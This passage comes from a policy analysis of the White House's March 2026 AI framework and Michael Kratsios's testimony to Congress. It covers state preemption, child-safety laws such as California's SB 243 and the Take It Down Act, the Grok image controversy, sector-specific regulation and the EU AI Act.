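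States also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. For example, an accountant may prepare a tax return by hand, so a state could not make it unreasonably hard to prepare one with AI. How far this would limit states depends largely on the word "unduly", which the White House did not define.

Finally, states could not penalize AI developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. If a swindler used a chatbot to write fake invoices, the state could prosecute the swindler but not the chatbot's developer. Cooper and colleagues compare this to the legal protections for gun manufacturers and social media platforms. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since a developer cannot foresee every crime. But the rule, read literally, has no exception for a developer who knew about the misuse and did nothing, and it would remove one reason to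 build safeguards.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission, called the document a "half-measure". He said preemption works only if a comprehensive federal standard replaces what the states have built. Beyer had raised the same objection before there was a written proposal. The White House had given much more detail about what states must not do than about what federal law would do in their place.

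### Four state laws

Beyer gave Kratsios four examples of what states were doing. Kratsios replied by listing the carve-outs but did not say how the framework would treat any of the four examples. The table compares the examples with the December order's exemptions and the March recommendations.

| Beyer's example | Status | December order | March 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, discrimination in hiring | Replaced in May 2026; narrower law due January 1, 2027 | Not exempt | Depends on what is "undue" |
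| California, transparency of AI models | In effect since January 2026 | Not exempt | Probably barred as regulation of AI development |
| New York, disclosure by chatbots | In effect since November 2025 | Not exempt, except perhaps as child safety | Depends on what is "undue" |
| Florida, apps that make sexualized images of minors | Beyer named no bill or statute | Exempt as child safety | Probably kept, though perhaps not against model developers |

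The Colorado law Beyer had in mind has been replaced. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, and it will apply from January 1 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

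The old act required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Trump had singled it out in his order because he thought it might force AI models to give false results. DLA Piper notes that the new law drops that duty. An employer must instead tell applicants that it uses software in hiring decisions. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the software's part in the decision, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable.

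Trump's specific complaint therefore no longer applies, but the new law still falls outside his exemptions. Under the March text, an opponent could argue that the law burdens the use of AI, because an employer may lawfully read résumés by hand without any of these duties. Colorado could answer that requiring a notice and an appeal is not an undue burden. Its ordinary laws against discrimination in hiring would survive either way, because they apply to every employer. Nabil would have left this kind of law to the states. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's order, wants Congress to distinguish "Colorado-style ideological mandates" from protections such as child safety and transparency. The new law is now mostly about transparency, so it is less clear which category it falls into.

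Beyer did not name the California law, but SB 53 fits his description. None of the exemptions Kratsios listed covers it, so it was already unprotected in January. By March the White House went further and wanted to bar states from regulating AI development at all. California could argue that SB 53 regulates what developers publish rather than how they build models, but that argument would be hard to win because the law also requires large developers to adopt safety plans. SB 53 might have survived under the America First Policy Institute's distinction.

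Beyer was probably referring to New York's law on AI companions, which requires them to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The December exemption covers the law if it counts as a child-safety law, but it also protects adults. It sounds like a consumer protection the White House wanted to keep, but the March text keeps laws of general applicability, and this one applies only to AI. Still, New York would have a good case that a short reminder is not an undue burden.

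**Florida.** In Lima-Strong's transcript, Beyer describes apps that produce sexualized images "in mirrors", almost certainly a mishearing of "of minors". This was his easiest case. Child safety came first on Trump's list, and in March the White House told Congress not to stop states from enforcing general bans on child sexual abuse material, including when AI generates it. Florida could punish the person who made an image and probably the company behind the app. But it might not be able to punish the developer of the model the app runs on, because of the limit on blaming developers for other people's crimes.

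### State and federal sandboxes

Kratsios invited states to write more AI policy when he told Mike Kennedy of Utah that he wanted "more" regulatory sandboxes like Utah's. Each state would presumably write its own sandbox rules, so sandboxes in all fifty states would also be a patchwork.

He could reply that sandboxes are voluntary. A start-up can ignore a state's sandbox but not its rules on hiring software. This suggests that he objected less to differences between states in general than to those that impose burdens. Trump had drawn the same distinction in December, when he allowed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that promote AI innovation alongside its list of onerous ones.

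A state sandbox can relax the state's own rules but not federal ones. Utah, for example, could not exempt a medical device from FDA approval. In section V of its March recommendations, the White House asked Congress to create federal sandboxes for AI applications, which could in principle relax federal rules too. The recommendations did not mention state sandboxes, although Kratsios had hoped the framework would encourage more of them.

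The federal request was a single sentence that did not specify who would run the sandboxes, which rules they could suspend or for how long. Ted Cruz had already introduced a more specific bill in the Senate, which would give AI developers two-year waivers from regulations, renewable up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Nabil had asked for tighter terms. He wanted Congress to authorize sandboxes, including some that span several agencies, because programs that depend on White House coordination may not outlast an administration. He also wanted narrow waivers with fixed end dates, and he wanted agencies to record how the results changed their rules.

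## Protecting children

In January, Kratsios described two separate goals for protecting children. At CES he hoped for a framework that "looks out for America's youth and children", which suggests new federal protections. At the hearing he said the legislation should not preempt state laws on child safety. Both goals date from the December order in the Federal Register. Congress could meet one without the other, either by passing national rules for children's chatbots that override stricter state ones or by leaving the state laws alone and adding nothing of its own.

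### What Kratsios told Whitesides and Lofgren

George Whitesides asked Kratsios what responsibilities the companies that develop and deploy AI should have for child safety. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios replied that the administration was working hard "to identify the gaps in the safeguards for children". He then talked about the AI Education Task Force he chaired, which tried to teach children how to use AI and when not to trust it. He also encouraged Congress to work with First Lady Melania Trump, and said he cared about the subject as a new parent. He did not name anything a developer should have to do.

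Zoe Lofgren's questions were harder to deflect because they concerned one company, xAI. Around the New Year, users of Musk's social network X had prompted xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Lofgren said Musk had responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, which she called "a revenue stream for child pornography". Federal agencies could use Grok under a deal xAI had signed in September 2025. Lofgren asked whether Kratsios had helped arrange the deal, whether agencies were still using Grok, and whether he had briefed Trump or contacted the Justice Department.

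Kratsios said he had no part in procurement decisions and was not personally involved with Grok. He left most of her other questions unanswered. As a general principle, he said, misuse of AI called for accountability, "not necessarily blanket restrictions on the use and development of that technology". He said federal employees who misused a government AI tool should lose their positions.

But Lofgren had not accused federal employees of making the images. She pointed out that even if the government fired employees who did, it would still be paying Musk "until he creates a barrier to this misuse". Laura Friedman, another California Democrat, later asked Kratsios to commit to ending partnerships with AI companies that broke the law or violated "basic decency". He again answered that employees who misused the tools should be held accountable.

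Both times Kratsios put the responsibility on the user. That is defensible, because the same software can brighten a vacation photo or undress a classmate, and the person typing the request knows which they want. But only the company can block all requests to undress people, and Lofgren was asking about the company. In March the White House applied a similar view to state law, proposing that states should not penalize developers for other people's crimes.

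### Whom the Take It Down Act binds

Kratsios cited the Take It Down Act to Lofgren as proof that the administration was willing to "implement guardrails", and he also mentioned it to Whitesides. Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025. It binds people who publish intimate images and platforms that host them, but it does not require AI developers to stop their models from producing such images.

The first part of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years. If the victim is a minor, they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the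 child, or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The act leaves child pornography to older federal laws.

The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. They must let victims request the removal of an image and, within 48 hours of a valid request, take down the image and any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part and, according to its guidance, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

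Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to comply, so when Kratsios cited the act in January, victims of the Grok images could not yet use it to demand removal. Prosecutors could already use the criminal part, but only against the people who prompted Grok, not xAI or Musk, according to CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as an "intimate visual depiction".

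CyberScoop suggested that those victims could rely on the ban on digital forgeries instead. This probably would not work, because Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The act also does not expressly let victims sue, as the National Association of Attorneys General noted in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

Even with both parts in force, a victim has to find each new image and report it. A coalition of state attorneys general wanted more and urged xAI to disable Grok's ability to make such images, according to McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform. Now What?*. Whitesides had asked Kratsios about this sort of duty.

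The argument over who is responsible has since moved to the courts. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that by July 2026 police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Victims were suing xAI, which was suing one of its users.

### Section I of the March 2026 recommendations

The White House's March recommendations begin with protecting children. Section I opens with the statement that AI services "must take measures to protect children", which is firmer than anything Kratsios said in January, and then lists seven recommendations.

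| Recommendation to Congress | What Kratsios had said in January |
|---|---|
| Build on the Take It Down Act | Cited the act twice |
| Give parents tools to manage privacy settings, screen time, content and accounts | Nothing |
| Require age assurance on services that minors are likely to use | Nothing |
| Require features on those services that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm | Spoke of "gaps in the safeguards" but named none |
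| Affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI | Nothing |
| Avoid vague content standards and open-ended liability | Wanted accountability for misuse, "not necessarily blanket restrictions" |
| Let states enforce "generally applicable" laws protecting children | Said the framework should not preempt state child-safety laws |

Kratsios had foreshadowed the praise for an existing law and the caution about new burdens. The new duties for companies were more of a surprise. Section I doesn't mention AI literacy, which he had stressed to Whitesides, but the White House recommended AI training and youth programs in its section on education.

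The first recommendation doesn't ask Congress for anything specific. In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Kraus (2026) thinks its main purpose is to remind readers that the administration has already acted.

The proposed safety features could matter much more. Lofgren told Kratsios about chatbots that encouraged users with mental health problems to kill themselves, and he did not respond to that point. In March the White House asked Congress to make companies add features that reduce the risk of self-harm, at least for minors. But as Cooper and colleagues note, it did not specify which features. A company might satisfy a weak version of the rule by displaying a hotline number, while a strict version could require it to end conversations about suicide and alert a parent.

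The age checks and safety features would apply to services "likely to be accessed by minors", which might include a general chatbot that teenagers use for homework as well as products made for children. Lawmakers have argued for years over whether a company should owe duties only to users it knows are minors. In *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, Duball reads the phrase as a sign that the administration is open to such a standard. The wording itself suggests a broader test, because a service can be likely to attract minors even if its owner doesn't know which users are minors.

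The privacy recommendation is more modest. Kraus thinks it refers to laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, under which the FTC in 2025 finalized limits on using children's data to train AI models and target advertising. Writing those limits into a statute would stop the FTC from dropping them later. But the existing act protects only children under 13, so affirming it would do little for teenagers.

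The warning about liability is in tension with the rest of the section. Kraus calls the warning itself "fairly ambiguous and open-ended" and says the trade association NetChoice has already invoked it against an AI bill in Tennessee. Lawsuits are one way to make companies take safety seriously, especially when the rule they must follow is as general as "reduce the risks". If Congress limits lawsuits, it needs another means of enforcement, but the White House did not say who would enforce the new duties or what the penalties would be.

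Still, section I comes closer to federal regulation of AI companies than most of the document. Kraus counts parental controls and protections for children's privacy and mental health among the document's most demanding recommendations for the industry. On the first promise, the White House delivered more than Kratsios had led Congress to expect.

### The dispute over age assurance

Age assurance means any method of working out how old a user is, such as scanning a passport or asking a parent. The White House wanted methods that were "commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective", such as parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age.

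The main privacy objection is that a service cannot identify minors without checking adults too. If it asks for identity documents or face scans, it collects sensitive data that hackers can steal. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would be less candid if the company could link those conversations to a passport.

Supporters can reply that an age check need not reveal anyone's identity. A parent could set a child's age once on a phone, and the phone could send each app only the fact that the user is under 18. David Sacks seems to have had something similar in mind, since Kraus reports that Sacks praised Apple's and Google's family accounts a few days after the recommendations came out. This approach protects privacy better, but it fails when a parent never sets up the account or a teenager borrows an adult's phone. The checks that are hardest to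 get around tend to be the most intrusive, and the White House left Congress to choose among them.

The free-speech objection is that adults who can't or won't prove their age would lose access to lawful information. Minors have First Amendment rights too. A teenager might ask a chatbot about abuse at home, and a tool that lets parents manage "content exposure" could block the question or reveal it to an abusive parent.

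In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted some burden on adults when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages. The ruling only partly helps supporters of age assurance, because the law concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most of what a general chatbot writes is not in that category.

The White House did not ask Congress to bar minors from chatbots, so they could keep using them with parental controls and safety features. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate's vote against the moratorium, went further in her own draft AI bill, which would bar minors from using AI companions. The White House also warned against ambiguous content standards, which should reassure people who fear censorship. But if Congress wrote the safety rules vaguely, companies might block too much to avoid penalties, so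 whether that fear is justified depends on details the White House left out.

### A test case from California

California's SB 243 is a good test of the second promise, to leave state child-safety laws alone. It regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the ABA Journal, so it was in force when Kratsios testified. It was the first such law with protections tailored to minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

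Under California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company that offers such a chatbot must:

- tell users that it is not human, if a reasonable person could be fooled;
- maintain and publish a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
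- take reasonable measures to stop it from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If 50,000 teenagers each proved they were injured by one violation, the company would owe at least $50 million. The White House may have had this kind of liability in mind when it warned Congress about excessive litigation.

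The duties toward minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. This avoids the need to check everyone's age, but it gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors.

Under the January wording, SB 243 looks safe. Trump protected state AI laws "relating to" child safety protections, and Kratsios repeated the phrase almost exactly. The rules for minors clearly qualify. The suicide protocol covers adults too, but it probably relates to child safety because it is partly meant to protect teenagers.

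The March text is harder to apply because it describes the protected laws in two ways. In section I, the White House wants states to keep their "generally applicable laws protecting children, such as prohibitions on child sexual abuse material". In section VII, it wants them to keep "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children".

On a narrow reading, the White House meant to protect only laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. SB 243 would then fall outside the protection, because it applies only to chatbots. The word "including" supports this reading, because it makes the "particular laws" a subset of the general ones. The White House's example also supports it, since bans on child sexual abuse material predate AI.

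On a broad reading, "particular laws to protect children" could mean laws written specifically for children, which would include SB 243. Otherwise it is hard to see what "particular" adds. The White House was also under an order not to propose preempting child-safety laws, so a reader might assume that it meant to comply.

Kraus calls the narrow reading one possible interpretation and says it would conflict somewhat with Trump's order. He contrasts it with Blackburn's draft, which would keep any state child-safety law that protects minors better than the federal one. Cooper and colleagues repeat the phrase "generally applicable" without saying whether it covers laws written for AI. Duball notes that the White House did not directly mention state chatbot rules.

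The narrow reading fits the words better, especially in section I, where "particular" does not appear. If that reading is right, Kratsios and Sacks proposed something their instructions had ruled out. Nobody could sue them over it, because under section 9, the order creates no enforceable rights.

SB 243 could survive even on the narrow reading if its burdens are not "undue". Its reminders are as light a burden as those in New York's companion law, but the suicide protocol and the risk of lawsuits are heavier. Opponents could also argue that talking to a lonely teenager is lawful without AI, so a state should not unduly burden AI that does the same. California could answer that a companion chatbot, unlike a human friend, is a commercial product with millions of users.

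States can also improve their chances by drafting their laws differently. New Hampshire's child endangerment laws prohibit chatbots from encouraging a child to engage in sexually explicit conduct, according to the ABA Journal. Because those laws also apply to people, New Hampshire has a stronger claim than California to be enforcing a general law.

Kraus reports that Kratsios later suggested in an interview preempting state laws "banning particular verticals". He was responding to a New York bill on chatbots that give professional advice, such as legal advice, rather than companion chatbots. That could threaten the laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from practicing therapy without a license. SB 243 does not ban companion chatbots, so his remark may not apply to it.

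### The White House and a Utah bill

In February, four weeks after Kratsios told Congress about the child-safety carve-out, the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, a state bill with child-safety provisions. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety plans and child-protection plans. It would also have protected employees who reported safety concerns.

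The White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but does not mention children or explain the objection. Officials also spoke to Fiefia several times without offering changes that would make the bill acceptable, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) accuses the administration of breaking its word. It argues that Trump added the child-safety language as a compromise with his own voters, and that Sacks also assured people the administration would not use its new powers against child-safety rules.

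The promise Kratsios repeated concerned only what the White House would propose to Congress, so opposing HB 286 did not technically break it. Child protection was also only one part of the bill. The rest resembled California's SB 53, which Sacks had criticized as part of the patchwork, and the White House may have objected mainly to that. But officials could have asked Fiefia to drop the other provisions if they had wanted to keep the child-protection plans. Their refusal to suggest any changes is some evidence for the narrow reading of the March text, because it shows that the administration would oppose an AI-specific law even when part of it protected children.

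The bill died, and Melissa McKay of the Utah advocacy group Child First Policy Center blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Republican state lawmakers from 22 states cited the carve-out in Trump's order when they wrote to him on March 3, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). On March 20, the White House published recommendations that protected "generally applicable" laws instead.

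## Regulation by sector

If Congress overrode most state AI laws, federal agencies would have to do much of the remaining regulation. Kratsios told David Rouzer that he wanted a "use case sector-specific approach", according to Lima-Strong's transcript. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would continue to regulate AI medical diagnostics, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drones. He opposed "one-size-fits-all regulation" and called the European Union's AI Act "a terrific example of a mistake".

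Kratsios repeated this view in May, with the same two agencies as examples, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026).

### One device under two systems

Under sector-specific regulation, the agency already in charge of a field also makes the rules for AI in that field, while horizontal regulation applies one law to AI in every field. A government can do both, as the EU does with medical devices. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes the EU's device law as the specific rule, covering clinical safety and performance, and the AI Act as the general one, covering matters such as bias and transparency.

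Suppose a company makes software that looks for tumors in lung scans. In the United States it goes through roughly these steps, which Kratsios wanted to keep:

1. The company states what the software is for, such as helping radiologists find tumors.
2. It sends the FDA evidence that the software is safe and works for that purpose, often by comparing it with a similar device already on sale.
3. If the FDA is satisfied, the company can sell the software nationwide, without a second approval from an AI regulator.

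The EU adds a layer, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains in a guide to the official advice:

1. The company classifies the software under the device law, which determines whether an outside inspector, called a notified body, must check it before sale.
2. If so, the software will usually count as "high-risk" under the AI Act as well.
3. The company must then satisfy both laws. It can add the AI Act's controls to the quality system and technical files it already keeps, as long as it covers everything in both.

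So the European company still deals with device specialists but must also meet a second set of requirements. MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it lobbied unsuccessfully for "a single, sector-specific compliance pathway" to avoid this, while industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany. This supports Kratsios's complaint about duplicate rules, but MedTech Europe had asked the EU to apply the AI requirements through device law, not to drop them.

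### Federal agencies or states?

Kratsios wanted sector-specific rules to be the main way of regulating AI. Both regulators he gave as examples were federal agencies, and IAPP's report on the hearing noted that he still opposed regulation by the states. MeriTalk wrote that the framework would "leave room for sector-specific regulation," which makes sector rules sound like an exception to a broader AI law. Kratsios did not say that states would be free to regulate AI in particular sectors, as Colorado does with hiring and lending, though a reader could take MeriTalk's phrase that way.

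Kratsios's examples were drugs, medical devices and aviation, where the federal government already dominates safety regulation. They leave out the harder cases, in which the expert regulator is a state. States license doctors, for example, and do most of the regulating of insurance companies. If an insurer uses AI to set premiums, the official who knows most about premiums is a state insurance commissioner, who has no federal equivalent. Nabil's answer was to leave insurance mostly to the states. Kratsios never said whether a state regulator could be one of his sector regulators.

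### Self-driving cars

Regulating by sector can also mean writing new rules, as Kratsios had said at CES about self-driving cars. According to MeriTalk, he wanted the government to do "a much better job of accelerating the pace" of its rulemaking for them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety at the federal level. In *Road Rules*, a speech also given at CES, its administrator, Morrison, described its mission as saving lives, preventing injuries and reducing the economic costs of crashes. Many of its standards assume that a person is driving. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* gives the example of brake rules based on a foot control and specified pedal forces, which make little sense for a car without a pedal. Until NHTSA rewrites such a rule, the car's manufacturer needs an exemption from it.

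Kratsios exaggerated when he said that nobody could sell a self-driving car "unless the government says it's okay". American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, so a self-driving car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals may need no special federal permission before it is sold. His claim is more accurate for designs that depart from the standards.

The example is good evidence for leaving rules to specialists, since a general AI regulator would not know how hard a car should brake. It also shows a risk of this approach, because here the existing agency is causing the delay. Relying on existing agencies means accepting how slowly they write rules, unless Congress or the White House speeds them up.

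### How far the EU's AI Act is "one-size-fits-all"

The AI Act regulates AI systems by their risk and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The examples below come mainly from the European Commission's *AI Act*, and the dates come from the law firm Cooley.

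| Category | Examples | Treatment | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | Banned | February 2025 for most bans |
| High risk, stand-alone | Software that sorts job applications or scores exams | Duties on data, documentation and quality control, among others | December 2, 2027 |
| High risk, in a regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | The same duties, alongside the product's own law | August 2, 2028 |
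| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure to users; labels | August 2, 2026 for new systems |
| Minimal risk | Most other AI | No duties specific to this category | None |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Separate duties for the model's developer | August 2025 |

"One-size-fits-all" accurately describes only part of the EU AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems face the same general list of duties whether the system sorts job applications or helps a surgeon. But the Commission says most AI systems pose little or no risk, and those have few duties or none. The Act classifies a stand-alone system as high-risk largely by its use, and regulation by "use case" is what Kratsios told Rouzer he wanted.

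The EU handles one of his two examples much as he would. It does not apply the high-risk duties directly to aircraft, including drones. Instead, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes rules under the civil aviation law.

Kratsios also told Rouzer that a law like the EU's leads to "less innovation". He offered no evidence, and there could not have been much in January 2026, because the EU law's duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect. Companies may have held back products in anticipation, but the effect of that would be hard to separate from the effects of Europe's other disadvantages, such as less venture capital.

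His claim in May that Europe's attempt at a single AI law "hasn't gone very well" was better supported. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them by sixteen months, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. One reason was that companies had no finished technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's timeline shows that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

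The amendments also moved the EU partway toward regulation by sector. Industrial machinery will follow its own safety law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can switch off specific AI Act duties where the product's own law has similar ones, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices still have a dual system.

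Some European critics wanted much larger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the EU has delayed the mistake Kratsios described without correcting it.

But the EU has kept some rules that apply across sectors. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and from December 2, 2026, the same amending law bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Cooley explains that the ban covers a developer who never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable result of how the system works and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Zoe Lofgren wanted something similar from xAI when she asked Kratsios about Grok. It is hard to see which agency would have written that rule under a purely sector-based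 system, because making such images doesn't fall within any one sector.

### Section V of the March 2026 recommendations

In March, the White House kept to Kratsios's position. Section V of its *National Policy Framework* (2026) says Congress should not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Congress should instead support AI applications through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and "industry-led standards".

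Rouzer had heard the part about existing regulators at the January hearing. Kratsios had not mentioned the ban on a new regulator there, though it follows naturally from that part. The ban covers only bodies that make rules, so Congress could still set up or expand one that just tests AI models, as CAISI does.

Industry-led standards were a change of emphasis from January, when Kratsios talked mostly about NIST, the federal standards institute. He told Sarah McBride that the greatest work NIST could do was to develop the science of measuring models, so that a bank, hospital or farm could evaluate the one it planned to use. The two ideas are compatible, since NIST often brings companies together to agree on standards rather than imposing its own. Europe's missed deadlines suggest that standards could also be late in the United States, but a delay would affect American companies less because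 they would not need the standards to comply with a general AI law.

The section does not specify whether "existing regulatory bodies" include state regulators. A state insurance commissioner fits that description, but section VII mainly protects general laws. The commissioner could therefore probably apply the ordinary rules on unfair premiums to an insurer's AI, but might not be able to write special rules for it.

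The White House did not apply the sector approach consistently. In section I, it asked Congress to require age checks and safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use. A homework helper, a companion chatbot and a game would all have to comply, so this is a small piece of horizontal regulation. In May, after describing the sector approach, Kratsios said that some "national frameworks" were also necessary and gave child protection as his example. His objection to horizontal rules was therefore not absolute, and the disagreement with Europe is partly about how many such rules a country needs.

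### From a medical device to an AI agent

The lung-scan software is the easy case because one agency has the legal power to keep it off the market and employs people who can judge a clinical study.

Employers can use a program that ranks job applicants without approval from any federal agency. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the laws against discrimination at work, usually by investigating after someone complains. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain about it, although Kratsios could argue that the law already covers the harm because discrimination is illegal whether a manager or a program is responsible.

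Colorado's new law deals with this by requiring a notice, and the EU will put such software in its high-risk category. A federal agency might not be able to do the same on its own, and regulation by sector works here only if the regulator has the necessary powers. The commission cannot issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute. A notice requirement would therefore probably have to come from Congress, and the White House did not ask for one.

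In the Milken interview, the journalist Julia Boorstin asked Kratsios where chatbots fit in his scheme. He answered that the FDA would regulate the use of a large language model for a health issue, and that existing criminal law covers crimes committed with a chatbot.

That settles the matter for a chatbot sold as a symptom checker, but it is much less clear for a general one. Under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company can say that its chatbot is for writing, coding and general questions while millions of people ask it about chest pains. If the FDA accepts that description, nobody reviews the medical advice, but if it doesn't, the agency may end up supervising a product people use mostly for other things.

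The EU has a similar problem because its device law also depends on a product's intended purpose. But its AI Act requires the company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and it places separate duties on the developer of the underlying model. If the same company made both the model and the chatbot, a single body, the EU's AI Office, generally supervises the chatbot under the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These rules don't guarantee good medical advice, but they do make somebody responsible for the product as a whole.

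An AI agent carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions, and those tasks can cross sectors. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test results, books a specialist, applies for a loan to pay the bill and signs the contract. The FDA might oversee the first step and a financial regulator the third. If the agent misreads the results and borrows $20,000 for a treatment the patient doesn't need, the lender has still followed the lending rules and the clinic has treated a patient who asked for treatment. The agent made the mistake, and each regulator could reasonably think another should handle it.

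Kratsios partly addressed overlaps like this when he told Rouzer that his office, OSTP, brings agencies together through the National Science and Technology Council. He gave the example of a drone on a farm, which involves the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture. This coordination can help when several agencies have a claim to regulate a product, but it helps less when none does, and it does not give OSTP the power to write a rule itself.

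Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, raised a more basic problem with AI agents at the hearing. He counted at least six competing standards for how they communicate, and wanted common ones for privacy, record-keeping and binding contracts. He said that when one agent deals with another, the first question is who authorized it and which person it can be legally traced to. He thought NIST should convene the companies involved, and Kratsios said his team had just been discussing the same thing. Neither proposed leaving these standards to the sector agencies, and it is hard to see how a dozen agencies could each set their own rules for identifying an agent.

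### Expertise and its limits

The best reason for Kratsios's approach is that the same error rate matters more in some uses than in others. A program that is wrong 2% of the time may be excellent for sorting farm produce but unacceptable for landing aircraft. The FAA knows what failure rate aviation can tolerate, while a new AI agency would have to hire FAA staff to learn this. Existing agencies also have inspectors, penalties and decades of court rulings, so they can act on many AI products without waiting for Congress.

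Opponents who accept all of this can still object that no one would oversee the underlying model. One company's model may be used in a diagnostic device, a hiring tool and a bank's loan software. If it has a hidden flaw, three agencies may have to discover it separately, and none may have the power to make the developer fix it. The March recommendations would widen this gap because they would also stop the states from regulating AI development.

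Kratsios replied, in effect, that harm depends on use. If most businesses adopt smaller models, as he expected, and tune them with data that the large developers never had, testing the large model reveals little about the final product. This argument is persuasive for specialized software but weaker for general chatbots and agents, which many people use as the developer supplies them. It also does little to address dangerous abilities in the model itself, such as finding security holes in other people's software, which aren't confined to one sector.

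His argument about start-ups also partly conflicts with regulating by sector. In the May interview he said that "one single law for AI" does not work, and a few minutes later that he wanted a framework under which "there's only one law". He presumably meant that one level of government should be in charge, with several agencies under it. But a start-up selling the same product to hospitals, banks and airlines would then face rules that differ between federal agencies instead of between states. He could fairly answer that it would have to deal with those agencies anyway, and that a law covering all sectors would add to their rules.

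The other objection is about staff. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who used to work at OSTP, said at the hearing that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that the National Science Foundation had lost over a third of its employees. He asked how those losses fit with recruiting technologists into government. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the firings at NIST, defended reviewing how agencies were organized, and pointed to the 35,000 people who had shown interest in the Tech Force, a program that temporarily brings technology workers into government. Subramanyam replied that they would "agree to disagree", according to Scientific American.

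These numbers don't fully support Subramanyam's point, because neither agency regulates a sector and the numbers don't show whether the FDA or the FAA has enough AI specialists. The losses at NIST still matter to the plan because NIST develops the federal model evaluations, which Jay Obernolte described as a "toolbox" that would save each sector regulator from having to "reinvent the wheel". IAPP reported that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's funding, but that congressional appropriators voted in early January to increase it.

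In May, Kratsios said he could imagine every regulatory agency building the capacity to deal with AI in its field. That would take money and people. In March, the White House had asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, but it made no such request for the FDA, the FAA or any other sector regulator.

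## Advanced AI risks and other matters left open

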